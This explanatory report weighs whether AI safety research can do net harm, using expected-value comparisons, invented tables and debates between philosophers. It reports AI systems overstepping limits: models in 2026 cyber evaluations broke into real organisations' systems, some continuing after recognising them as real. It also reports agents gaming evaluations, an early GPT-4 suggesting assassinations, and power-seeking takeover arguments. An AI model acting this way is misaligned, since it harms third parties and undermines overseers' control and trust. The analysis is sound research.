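# Can AI safety research do more harm than good? How to compare the outcomes

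## What it means for safety research to do net harm

AI safety research is technical or theoretical work that aims to reduce the harm AI systems may cause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, divides this work into four areas: assessing a system's risks, building trustworthy and secure systems, controlling them once they are in use, and preparing society for the failures and misuse that still occur.

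Kirk-Giannini observes in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that most work in the field is based on the assumption that success would make the world safer. There is a smaller literature on whether some of this work has the opposite effect. The worry is that research might succeed, at least in part, and still leave people in more danger than if nobody had done it.

The idea that safety research could do net harm makes sense only if a project's aim, rather than its results, decides whether it counts as safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call this the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They find it in tension with some of the ways people in the field describe their work. It is still the convenient definition for the question of net harm, because defining safety research by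 its results would make "harmful safety research" a contradiction.

### Alignment, misalignment and misuse

Much safety research concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A misalignment catastrophe is a disaster that an AI system causes by pursuing goals no human intended. The standard worry is that a very capable system would gather power and resources, because these help with almost any goal, and take control away from humans in the process. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defends a version of this worry for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as hypothetical AI that outdoes humans at virtually every cognitive task. A misuse catastrophe is a disaster that people cause with a system that does what they ask, such as design a pathogen or help them seize a government.

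Whether better alignment reduces misuse depends on whose intentions the system follows. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) measures alignment against the developer's intentions. Better alignment in this sense can reduce misuse, because a chatbot that behaves as its developer wants will refuse a customer who asks for help with a bioweapon. Alignment with the user can increase misuse. The paper gives the example of an early version of the language model GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as someone who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field, with names and reasons. OpenAI never meant to release that version, and it trained the model further before the public release. But the case shows that a system can become more dangerous as it gets better at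 doing what its users want. Alignment with the developer gives no protection if the developer has bad intentions.

A full verdict on a piece of research also has to count its effects on other risks from AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (from unreliability to loss of control) and systemic risks, according to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. The systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

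### Expected value and conditional probability

Nobody knows in advance which disasters will happen, so any verdict has to rely on probabilities. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The conditional probability P(A | B), read as "the probability of A given B", is the probability that A happens supposing that B does. It equals the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of B.

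A hypothetical example with invented numbers illustrates both. A company can release a new system early or hold it back for more testing, and there are a hundred equally likely futures.

| | Accident | No accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early release | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Release held back | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 13 | 87 | 100 |

The overall, or unconditional, probability of an accident is 13 in 100, or 13%. The probability of an accident given an early release is 10 in 40, or 25%, and given that the company holds the system back it is 3 in 60, or 5%. These conditional probabilities differ from the probability that the company releases early *and* an accident follows, which is 10%. Reversing the condition also changes the result, since the probability that the release was early given an accident is 10 in 13, or about 77%.

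Now suppose, in another invented example, that an accident costs $200 million and nothing else matters. The expected loss is $26 million overall, $50 million given an early release and $10 million given a delay. All of these figures correctly describe the same hundred futures, but it is easy to compare two of different kinds without noticing.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who calls safety research dangerous may mean that it has some bad effects, that the world it leads to is dangerous, or that doing it makes the expected outcome worse than not doing it. Only the third is a claim of net harm. Similarly, a drug can have side effects, and the people who take it can be very ill, even if they would be no better off without it.

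Bad effects of safety research are easy to find, and researchers often admit them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point to constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model supplies the feedback that human raters would otherwise give. Its developers acknowledged that the method makes it easier to train systems that behave as their creators intend, including harmful ones. Guest and colleagues spend most of their paper on four ways alignment work could increase large-scale risks. They still expect, without contradiction, that funders can avoid enough of the damage to make such work very beneficial overall.

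It takes more argument to show that the resulting world is dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung offer a dilemma: if developers build misaligned AGI, it may disempower humanity, and if they build aligned AGI, the people who command it may do the same. If the second half is right, a world in which alignment has succeeded is not safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat it as a separate question whether that world is more dangerous than the world without that success. They describe a tradeoff that depends on context, and they examine which current techniques plausibly make misuse easier.

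Judging whether safety research does net harm requires forecasting outcomes with and without the research and comparing them. Kirk-Giannini proposes a test in a reply to Inchul Yum, who had argued that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe because malicious people find aligned systems easier to control. To a first approximation, Kirk-Giannini writes, an alignment strategy is good for safety if a safe outcome is more probable given the strategy than given some baseline. The baseline is what would happen if nobody did the research. By this test, Yum has to show that alignment adds more expected harm from misuse than it removes by making a misalignment catastrophe less likely.

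The shift in that last step from the probability of a safe outcome to expected harm is worth keeping, because unsafe outcomes differ enormously in how bad they are. Put in those terms, research is net-negative when

*expected value with the research < expected value under the baseline,*

with every effect counted, good and bad.

Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that people who take technical safety jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind can expect to do more harm than good, partly because methods for inspecting and aligning models can also support engineering. Since this claim is about jobs at three companies, a reader could accept it and still want the same research to go ahead at a university. Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, makes the broader but weaker claim that no field of technical safety work is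 sure to help regardless of where and how people apply its ideas. This doesn't imply that the research does net harm, but if Critch is right, judging whether it helps requires looking at the particular research and who will use it, not just the label "safety".

### How safety work could raise risk

On 19 June 2026 Elias Schmied posted *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who work on AI risk write. The list includes bad regulation, activism that turns people against the cause and a loss of integrity as the field grows, as well as the effects of technical work. Schmied does not think the efforts have been net-negative so far, and puts the chance that they have been net-positive at maybe 60%, with very little confidence in the number. Six routes to harm matter most for safety research itself.

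Safety research can do harm by making AI systems more obedient and so easier to misuse. A system that reliably does what its operators want can carry out a harmful plan with many steps, which an erratic system would spoil. Schmied also worries that many safety efforts make a human takeover more likely relative to an AI takeover, and that a human takeover might be worse.

Safety research can also do harm by making deployment faster or wider, since companies release, and customers buy, what they trust. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues list concerns about reliability and security among the leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, which are systems that act with some autonomy. They say progress on these concerns helps innovation as well as safety. But this progress also means that more agents are used, with whatever faults remain.

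Capability spillover occurs when safety research makes AI systems more capable or speeds up their development. Besides technical findings, Schmied mentions funding, publicity and the training of talent as sources of spillover, and notes that safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Research can also give false assurance by making a system look safer than it is or a problem look closer to a solution. Guest and colleagues recall a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, which human evaluators mistook for a grasp. Less obviously, a fix can give false assurance if it works on present systems but fails on stronger ones. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which was blatantly misaligned, although Microsoft could apparently have used existing training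 methods to make it less so. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's failure to do this may have been good for the world, because the episode did little harm and made many more people aware of the problem, while the same methods would not necessarily have worked on more capable systems. This is a guess about a single case that nobody can rerun, but the mechanism is plausible.

The remaining two routes affect how bad a failure is. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne) argues that safety measures tend to let systems grow more powerful before they fail, so that the failure does more damage. Partial success at alignment could also produce a near miss, an AI system whose goals are close to the intended ones but wrong in a way that makes the result very bad, conceivably worse than if its goals were nothing like the intended ones.

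Schmied's list opens with a remark by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin asked whether people on well-defined projects could be 60% confident of a benefit, or whether 51% was closer. Karnofsky said of the odds that work on AI does good, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49."

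Karnofsky argued that the odds of doing good get closer to even, "50+ε%" as he put it, as one takes more considerations into account. He was talking about effects on the next several billion years, and found 60/40 more reasonable for people who hope to have an effect on a smaller scale. He was not predicting that safety work will do more harm than good, and he called AI safety "a great cause to work in". His figure is also a probability of doing good, not an expected value. Research that will probably help can be net-negative in expectation if the harm it might do is large enough. A large enough possible benefit can likewise justify research that will probably hurt.

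### Three comparisons

Judging from a list of effects whether research does net harm requires a comparison, which could be of scenarios, worlds or actions. A comparison of scenarios sets the overall probability or expected harm of one kind of catastrophe, such as misuse, against that of another, such as misalignment. A comparison of worlds sets the total risk if some condition holds, such as researchers having solved alignment, against the total risk if it doesn't. A comparison of actions sets the expected outcome if people do the research against the expected outcome under the baseline. A claim of net harm is about actions, so comparisons of scenarios or worlds are relevant to it only with further assumptions.

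This report starts with the baseline against which to compare the research. It then compares scenarios and worlds, which can point in opposite directions. These comparisons are complicated by the fact that if we learned researchers had solved alignment, we would also learn other things about the world. The report next covers the effects on deployment and the pace of development, followed by the argument that assumes failure is certain. It then discusses outcomes worse than extinction, including near misses, which raise the problem of what scale to measure harm on. The last two topics are how to judge research when it is uncertain whether its effect is good or bad, and how much the comparisons together can support.

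## Choosing what to compare the research with

Two people can agree on everything a project does and still disagree about whether it does net harm, because they assume different baselines. A 2024 exchange between Yum and Kirk-Giannini in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* was largely about which baseline to use.

### The exchange over language agents

The dispute started with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023). A language agent has a large language model at its core and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in text files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that this design eases three problems. Developers can state a goal in words instead of writing a mathematical reward that the system might exploit. The agent can use common sense in new situations, where other systems tend to repeat habits from training.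 And people can read its plans. Setting misuse aside, they assumed that the risk of losing control over AGI is proportional to the difficulty of aligning it, so they concluded that language agents reduce that risk significantly.

In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) finds it plausible that language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions. But if they do, Yum argues, they also make it easier to align AI with intentions likely to harm humanity. Harmful systems would then become more likely, and the strategy would probably do more harm than good.

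That last step contains two claims, and the claim that harmful systems become more likely is much easier to defend. Armies, governments and criminals have strong incentives to build such systems, and easy alignment would let people who now lack the skill build them too. Yum doubts that access controls or built-in refusals would stop them, since software leaks and users find ways around safeguards. Even a powerful organisation planning a bioweapon might hesitate less if it could read the system's reasoning and check it for mistakes. These are all reasons to expect more harmful use than there would be without the research, which is the comparison needed to judge the research's effect.

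To argue that the strategy is detrimental overall, Yum lists seven good and seven bad outcomes of powerful aligned AI. The good ones include better cancer detection, wider access to education and economic growth. The bad ones include bioweapons, deepfakes, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs. He gives three reasons to think the bad outcomes weigh more. First, some are irreversible. A bioweapon could cause extinction, while none of the benefits guarantees survival. Second, malicious users skip the tests and approvals that slow down medical products. Third, causing harm is easier than sustaining a benefit. Yum admits that all this is speculative and thinks it would be too rash to conclude that people should avoid language agents entirely.

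Kirk-Giannini agrees that easier alignment may increase misuse, but he objects to adding up the table. Surveillance and cancer detection depend on computer vision and the underlying language models, which should improve whether or not anyone solves alignment, and he thinks the same is true of most other entries. An outcome that is equally likely either way does not affect the comparison, however good or bad it is. The comparison should measure how an alignment strategy changes each outcome's likelihood and value. He also points out that the table has no entry for a misalignment catastrophe, although the main argument for language agents was that they made one less likely.

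The following table applies his method to four outcomes. All the numbers are invented, and the values are in arbitrary units.

| Outcome | Value if it happens | Probability under the baseline | Probability with the alignment strategy | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better cancer detection | +10 | 90% | 92% | +0.2 |
| Mass surveillance | −20 | 80% | 82% | −0.4 |
| Bioweapon attack | −1,000 | 2% | 3% | −10 |
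| Misalignment catastrophe | −1,000 | 5% | 3% | +20 |

In the world with the strategy, the first three outcomes add up to 9.2 − 16.4 − 30 = −37.2. The same outcomes add up to −27 under the baseline, so the strategy is responsible for only −10.2. Including the misalignment catastrophe brings the total change to +9.8, but whether the total is positive depends on how much the strategy reduces the risk of that catastrophe. If it cut the risk only to 4% instead of 3%, the total would be −0.2.

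Yum has a partial answer. He accepts that other technologies could lead to the outcomes in his table, and claims only that language agents make them cheaper and easier to reach. If he is right, few rows have a change of exactly zero. But then he has to apply his three reasons to the changes, not to the outcomes. Irreversibility, probably the strongest of the three, also counts in favour of alignment once the table includes a misalignment catastrophe, because people may never regain control of a powerful system after losing it.

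Kirk-Giannini's baseline is open to question too. For simplicity, he supposes that AI research continues at its normal rate and nobody adopts any alignment strategy. But developers already use other alignment methods, such as constitutional AI, and would presumably have kept using them if nobody had proposed language agents. A comparison with that situation would count only the safety and misuse that language agents add beyond existing methods. Both amounts are smaller, and it isn't obvious which shrinks more. Holding the rate of progress fixed also rules out any effect of alignment work on the pace of AI development. Kirk-Giannini gives good reason to think that Yum hasn't established net harm, but he doesn't establish, or claim to establish, a net benefit.

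### Do misaligned systems fail harmlessly?

Yum responds to the objection that misaligned AI is dangerous enough already. He says the chaotic results of misaligned systems are "often relatively harmless or benign", such as when translation software garbles a name or a virtual assistant gives the location of cheese unprompted. He considers a system that reliably serves a malicious operator to be almost always a substantial danger.

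Kirk-Giannini concedes that if misalignment were sure to be benign, nobody should accept more misuse in order to reduce it. But he notes that these examples are of simple systems, while people who fear a misalignment catastrophe are worried about advanced agents that act competently in ways nobody intended.

Kirk-Giannini has the stronger argument. Even if failures are "often harmless", rare ones can account for almost all of the expected harm. Failures can also become rarer and more damaging at the same time. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the model to be the best-aligned it had released. It also found the model significantly more capable than earlier ones, including at working around restrictions, and reported that it sometimes took concerning actions to get past obstacles to a task. We can infer little from weaker models' harmless failures about how much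 damage a model like this could do. Yum's point about malicious operators is similarly incomplete, because the expected harm from misuse depends on how many people try and how often they succeed, as well as on how dangerous each attempt is.

### One project, one researcher or the whole field

Yum and Kirk-Giannini argue about a whole strategy. Other claims of net harm are about a job, a paper or the entire field, and each needs its own baseline. The baseline for a single paper is a world much like the actual one with the paper missing. Judging the whole field means comparing it with the last couple of decades without it, when DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic might have started differently or not at all. Nobody can describe that history with much confidence, but few people have to decide whether the field should exist. Researchers choose projects and funders choose grants, so they need to consider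 the marginal effect, which is the difference that one more researcher or project makes.

The marginal effect can differ a lot from the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of the field removes one percentage point of catastrophic risk. Growing from one researcher to 1,024 takes ten doublings, which removes ten points, or about 0.01 points per researcher. One more researcher adds log₂(1,025/1,024) ≈ 0.0014 of a doubling and so removes about 0.0014 points, roughly a seventh of the average.

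Suppose every researcher also adds 0.002 points of risk through capability spillover. The field as a whole still lowers risk by about eight points, but the newest researcher raises it by 0.0006 points. So the field can do a lot of good overall even if the next person to join it does net harm.

These numbers are based on the assumption that benefits diminish as work is added and harms don't. The opposite is possible. A team may achieve little until it has enough people, so the person who completes it adds more than the average member. Or most of the spillover may come from the first publication of an idea, so that later work on the idea adds safety with little further harm. A funder has to judge which pattern fits the work.

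### Who would do the work otherwise

If a researcher turns a project down, somebody else may do it. Suppose the project is worth +7 in invented units and there is an 80% chance that another researcher would otherwise do the same work equally well. Then taking it on adds only 7 − 0.8 × 7 = 1.4. With the same 80% chance, taking on a project worth −5 adds −1. The chance that someone else would do the work can therefore reduce the harm added by taking on a harmful project, but it can't make taking it on beneficial.

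The net effect of taking the project depends on how well the other researcher would do it, and can be negative. If their version would be worth +10, the net effect is 7 − 0.8 × 10 = −1, so doing useful work leaves the world slightly worse off. If they would be careless and produce something worth −3, the net effect is 7 − 0.8 × (−3) = 9.4. A full account would also include what each researcher would have done with the time instead.

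The replacement can now be an AI system. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared their results. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the evaluation disqualified any method that clearly lowered the small model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

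Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

*share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).*

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. For each failure, the researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

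For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. The headline figures in Anthropic's summary are even less comparable. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the agents' figure is an average over the best methods from several runs, while the humans' is an average over all six of their proposals.

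Whether agents would replace researchers depends on costs as much as scores. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour in model use, and the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128 and one researcher working the full eight hours costs $1,200, excluding the computing for training in both cases. So someone working to improve a model's score on an existing safety benchmark should now assume a fairly high chance that the work would happen without them, if a company chooses to run the agents.

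This doesn't extend to safety research in general, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that people already know how to measure. An agent has nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Work on finding unknown failures, building benchmarks and checking the agents is harder to replace, and may become more valuable as the agents improve.

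### The 2026 evaluation incidents

One case shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during safety tests. The company runs such tests before releasing a model to find out how good it is at hacking and what safeguards it needs. The models had to find information hidden on a simulated network. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside evaluation partner had left the connection open.

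Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It found six runs in which a model attacked real systems. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of live data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 outside machines, after convincing itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the attacks.

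The count later rose. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the first review had missed a batch of transcripts, and that an earlier break-in dated from January. Most of what outsiders know still comes from Anthropic, though it has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that in October the company also began giving a METR team the kind of access employees have, for wider risk assessments, and that METR will publish the results.

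The models in these incidents pursued their assigned goal with some skill, but in the wrong place, so these were not the comic failures Yum had in mind. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. About a month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* added two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The incidents count against the idea that misaligned systems merely produce nonsense, but the damage was nowhere near catastrophic, so they do not show that a catastrophe is likely.

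Compared with a properly isolated evaluation, the tests did net harm. Isolation would have given Anthropic nearly the same information about the models' abilities without the break-ins. It would not have shown how the models behave when they come across real systems, which is useful to know, but the organisations whose systems were broken into never agreed to take part. The precautions Anthropic lists, checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the runs as they happened, are ordinary. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. But isolation gets harder as models improve. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, and some testers want internet access to make tests realistic. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, where the model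 also took unauthorised actions.

The comparison with no evaluation depends on what the company would have done with the untested model. If it had kept the model off the market, there would have been no break-ins during testing and no customers to misuse it. If it had released the model, many more people would have had access to abilities that nobody had measured. However, the tested models ran without the protections that Anthropic adds before release, and the company says those protections would have blocked what happened. An untested release with those protections might have avoided these incidents, but the company would have skipped the tests meant to show whether the protections were strong enough for the new model.

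With invented figures for expected harm, and leaving out the benefits of the model itself, the comparison might look like this:

| | Harm during testing | Harm afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation as it happened | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Isolated evaluation | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| No evaluation, model held back | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| No evaluation, model released with the usual protections | 0 | 35 | 35 |

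Isolated tests are followed by slightly more harm because the company doesn't learn from the break-ins. On these figures, the tests did 3 units more harm than isolated tests, 19 more than holding the model back, and 11 less than releasing it untested.

Only the last two rows are possible baselines for judging whether the tests were net-negative. An isolated evaluation is a better way to do the same research, so comparing the tests with it shows that Anthropic and its partner should have been more careful, not that they should have skipped the tests. If, without the tests, there was an 80% chance that Anthropic would have released the model and a 20% chance that it would have held it back, the expected harm under the baseline is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 5 = 29. That is more than the 24 with the tests, so the tests did some good on balance. They would be net-negative if the chance of holding the model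 back was above about 37%.

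## Comparing kinds of catastrophe and comparing worlds

Researchers might solve alignment with or without any particular project, and the disasters to worry about differ depending on whether they do. Three numbers are enough to begin with. Let q be the probability that researchers solve alignment before anyone builds AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Let a be the probability of a catastrophe if they solve it, and m the probability if they don't. Then

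*total risk = qa + (1 − q)m.*

We assume for now that a misuse catastrophe requires aligned AI, because nobody can carry out a plan with a system that won't follow it, and that a misalignment catastrophe requires unaligned AI. So a covers only misuse catastrophes and m covers only misalignment catastrophes. We also assume that every catastrophe is equally bad, but we drop this assumption in a later section on outcomes worse than extinction.

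The following table shows two cases with invented numbers.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that researchers solve alignment (q) | 95% | 10% |
| Risk if they do (a) | 10% | 40% |
| Risk if they don't (m) | 40% | 20% |
| Overall probability of a misuse catastrophe, qa | 9.5% | 4% |
| Overall probability of a misalignment catastrophe, (1 − q)m | 2% | 18% |
| Total risk | 11.5% | 22% |

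In Case 1, a misuse catastrophe is almost five times as likely as a misalignment catastrophe, but only because researchers will almost certainly succeed at alignment. The world where alignment succeeds has only a quarter of the risk of the world where it fails. The fact that alignment research leads to the more likely disaster therefore doesn't show that the research is a mistake.

Case 2 is the reverse. Solving alignment would double the risk, from 20% to 40%, even though misalignment is more than four times as likely as misuse.

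Comparing scenarios means comparing qa with (1 − q)m, so misuse is more likely when a/m is greater than (1 − q)/q. Comparing worlds means comparing a with m, so the aligned world is more dangerous when a/m is greater than 1. The two tests are the same only if q is 50%. Otherwise, they disagree whenever a/m is between 1 and (1 − q)/q. In Case 1, a/m is 0.25 and (1 − q)/q is about 0.05, so misuse is more likely even though the aligned world is less dangerous. In Case 2, a/m is 2 and (1 − q)/q is 9, so misuse is less likely even though the aligned world is more dangerous.

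The comparison of scenarios can't give the sign of alignment research because its result depends on q, which is the very thing the research is supposed to change. If a and m stay as they are in Case 1 and only q varies, the results are:

| Chance of solving alignment | Misuse catastrophe | Misalignment catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 32% | 34% |
| 50% | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 80% | 8% | 8% | 16% |
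| 95% | 9.5% | 2% | 11.5% |

Misuse goes from being the less likely catastrophe to the more likely one, while the total risk falls by about two thirds. Similarly, better treatment of infections means that more people live long enough to die of cancer, but few people would consider this a drawback of antibiotics.

### Where the danger lies

Comparing scenarios is still useful for seeing where the danger lies now. In Case 1, stopping all misuse would reduce total risk by 9.5 percentage points, while guaranteeing that alignment succeeds would reduce it by only 1.5, from 11.5% to 10%. A funder who believed these numbers should probably pay for work against misuse next, unless that work is much harder. The funder could still think that alignment research had been an excellent investment up to then.

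Knowing where the danger comes from is not enough to choose a remedy. In Case 2, misalignment accounts for 18 of the 22 points, but making systems aligned would raise the total. Lowering m, for instance by containing unaligned systems or not building them, would reduce it.

*Loss of alignment is not the high order bit for AI risk*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that humanity will face deliberate harm from systems weaker than AGI before it faces a misalignment catastrophe from AGI. A 15% risk of misalignment catastrophe would therefore apply only if humanity got through the earlier danger. If the chance of getting through were 60%, a figure made up for illustration, the overall risk from misaligned AGI would be 9%, against 40% from the earlier harm. This is a reason to work on deliberate harm first, as the post recommends while calling alignment "not unimportant", but it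 is not evidence that alignment research does harm.

The ranking of dangers also affects what AI companies think they should do. *The cruel trade off between AI misuse and AI x risk concerns* describes a company that considers itself responsible and worries mainly about misuse, which gives it a reason to race towards a powerful defensive AGI before somebody worse gets one. People who worry mainly about accidents and think alignment is hard see racing as one of the worst things the company could do. Racing could change q, a and m all at once, so neither ranking is enough to justify the choice.

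### How dangerous each world is

To compare worlds, one needs some idea of a and m. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that both are substantial.

They argue for a high m from the standard worry that a misaligned AGI would seek power. Sharadin objects that extreme power may serve a goal no better than moderate power, and that attempting a takeover has costs. They reply that the costs would be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that extreme power is useful for goals without limits in time or space, such as "maximize pleasure" as opposed to "have fun tonight". A capable system could also gather power while pursuing its goal directly, much as people drink water to stay alive while looking after their health in other ways.

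The other objection is that an AGI may not pursue a single consistent goal. Training may instead leave it with many competing habits, each active in particular situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that an AGI would almost certainly be able to plan, because planning is so useful, and that a planner would notice the value of power. The habits themselves could also include seeking power, since training keeps the habits that work.

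These replies are reasonable, but they don't produce a number. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the argument credible but say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. They also concede that a misaligned system might be less likely to seek extreme power if it has closed-ended goals or does not consistently maximise a goal. So m depends on what kind of unaligned system people build.

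Other published estimates are easy to mistake for m. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Alignment could still succeed under that assumption, because existing methods may be good enough, as the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso believes. Dalrymple's figure is therefore closer to the total risk without further alignment progress, qa + (1 − q)m, and it covers only extinction. As an invented example, suppose existing methods have a 90% chance of being enough, and the risk of extinction is 2% if they are. A total risk of 6.5%, the midpoint of Dalrymple's range, would then imply that m is 47%.

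Philosophers also disagree about q. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to a critic who argues that humanity could survive powerful AI by aligning it. They doubt this partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with human goals. A low q is discouraging, but it doesn't affect whether a is above or below m, because success could be very unlikely and still be very good.

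To argue for a high a, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung build on an argument by Simon Friederich. A completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, so people with a monopoly on such a system would have far more power than any present technology gives. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung refine this by asking whose goals the system follows, and they call this group the alignment target. Anyone outside the group has no protection, since the system gives their interests no weight. Alignment doesn't by definition leave anyone unprotected, however, because the group could include every being whose interests matter morally.

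*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more practical objection that a concentration of power does not by itself establish a catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. One also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the ways of correcting it fail. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have an answer for a monopoly, since an AGI strong enough to dominate humanity could presumably also overpower courts and armies. Their answer is weaker if several rival groups have aligned systems of similar strength. They say that any of the owners could then try to subjugate everyone else, but the attempt could fail because the rivals would have some means of resisting.

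On the other hand, a could be high even without misuse. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that a successfully aligned system can still do harm through its interactions with other systems and institutions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the example of militaries that develop autonomous weapons because each fears that its opponents will. Assuming that a consists only of misuse leaves out such risks.

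In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present a dilemma that makes a separate conditional claim about each world, such as "If we build aligned AGI, this might cause an AGI misuse catastrophe". The dilemma leaves open whether a or m is higher, although the paper's title could suggest a ranking. Later they argue for a tradeoff in which more alignment, other things being equal, lowers the risk of an AI takeover and raises the risk of misuse. They accept that the combined effect could be positive or negative, and they do not claim that alignment research is net-negative. They conclude that alignment techniques might be worth using even if they inevitably increased misuse, "depending on the magnitude of the increases and reductions in risks".

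### When misuse can happen in both worlds

AI can be misused even if researchers haven't solved alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that operators can't use an AGI for a long plan unless it is aligned well enough to follow one, which seems right. But they also note that partial alignment might be enough for a single act, which could be catastrophic. Some harmful uses need hardly any alignment. One example they give is AI tools that predict new, highly toxic chemicals and have no plans of their own. People already misuse chatbots through jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks work because the model doesn't behave as its developer intended, so better alignment in that sense would prevent them.

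With misuse in both worlds, the risks might look like this (the numbers are again invented, and each future counts under whichever catastrophe comes first):

| | Alignment solved | Alignment not solved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 12% | 8% | +4 |
| Misalignment | 0% | 22% | −22 |
| Total | 12% | 30% | −18 |

If the chance of solving alignment is 60%, the overall probability of a misuse catastrophe is 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 8% = 10.4%, and the overall probability of a misalignment catastrophe is 0.4 × 22% = 8.8%. Misuse is again more likely, but most of the misuse risk exists whether or not alignment is solved. Solving alignment raises that risk by only 4 percentage points, from 8% to 12%, while lowering misalignment risk from 22% to zero. Kirk-Giannini made the same kind of objection to Yum's table of outcomes.

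The 4-point increase in misuse may also combine a larger increase in one kind with a decrease in another, since alignment with the developer can reduce misuse by customers and still help a developer who wants to do harm. Guest and colleagues call this second effect the bad principal problem, where the principal is whoever the system is aligned with. Alignment also makes the system safer for a bad principal to use. For example, the table's increase from 8% to 12% when alignment succeeds might consist of misuse by outsiders falling from 7% to 3% and misuse by principals rising from 1% to 9%. Almost all the effort against misuse should then go into deciding who controls the systems.

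### From worlds to actions

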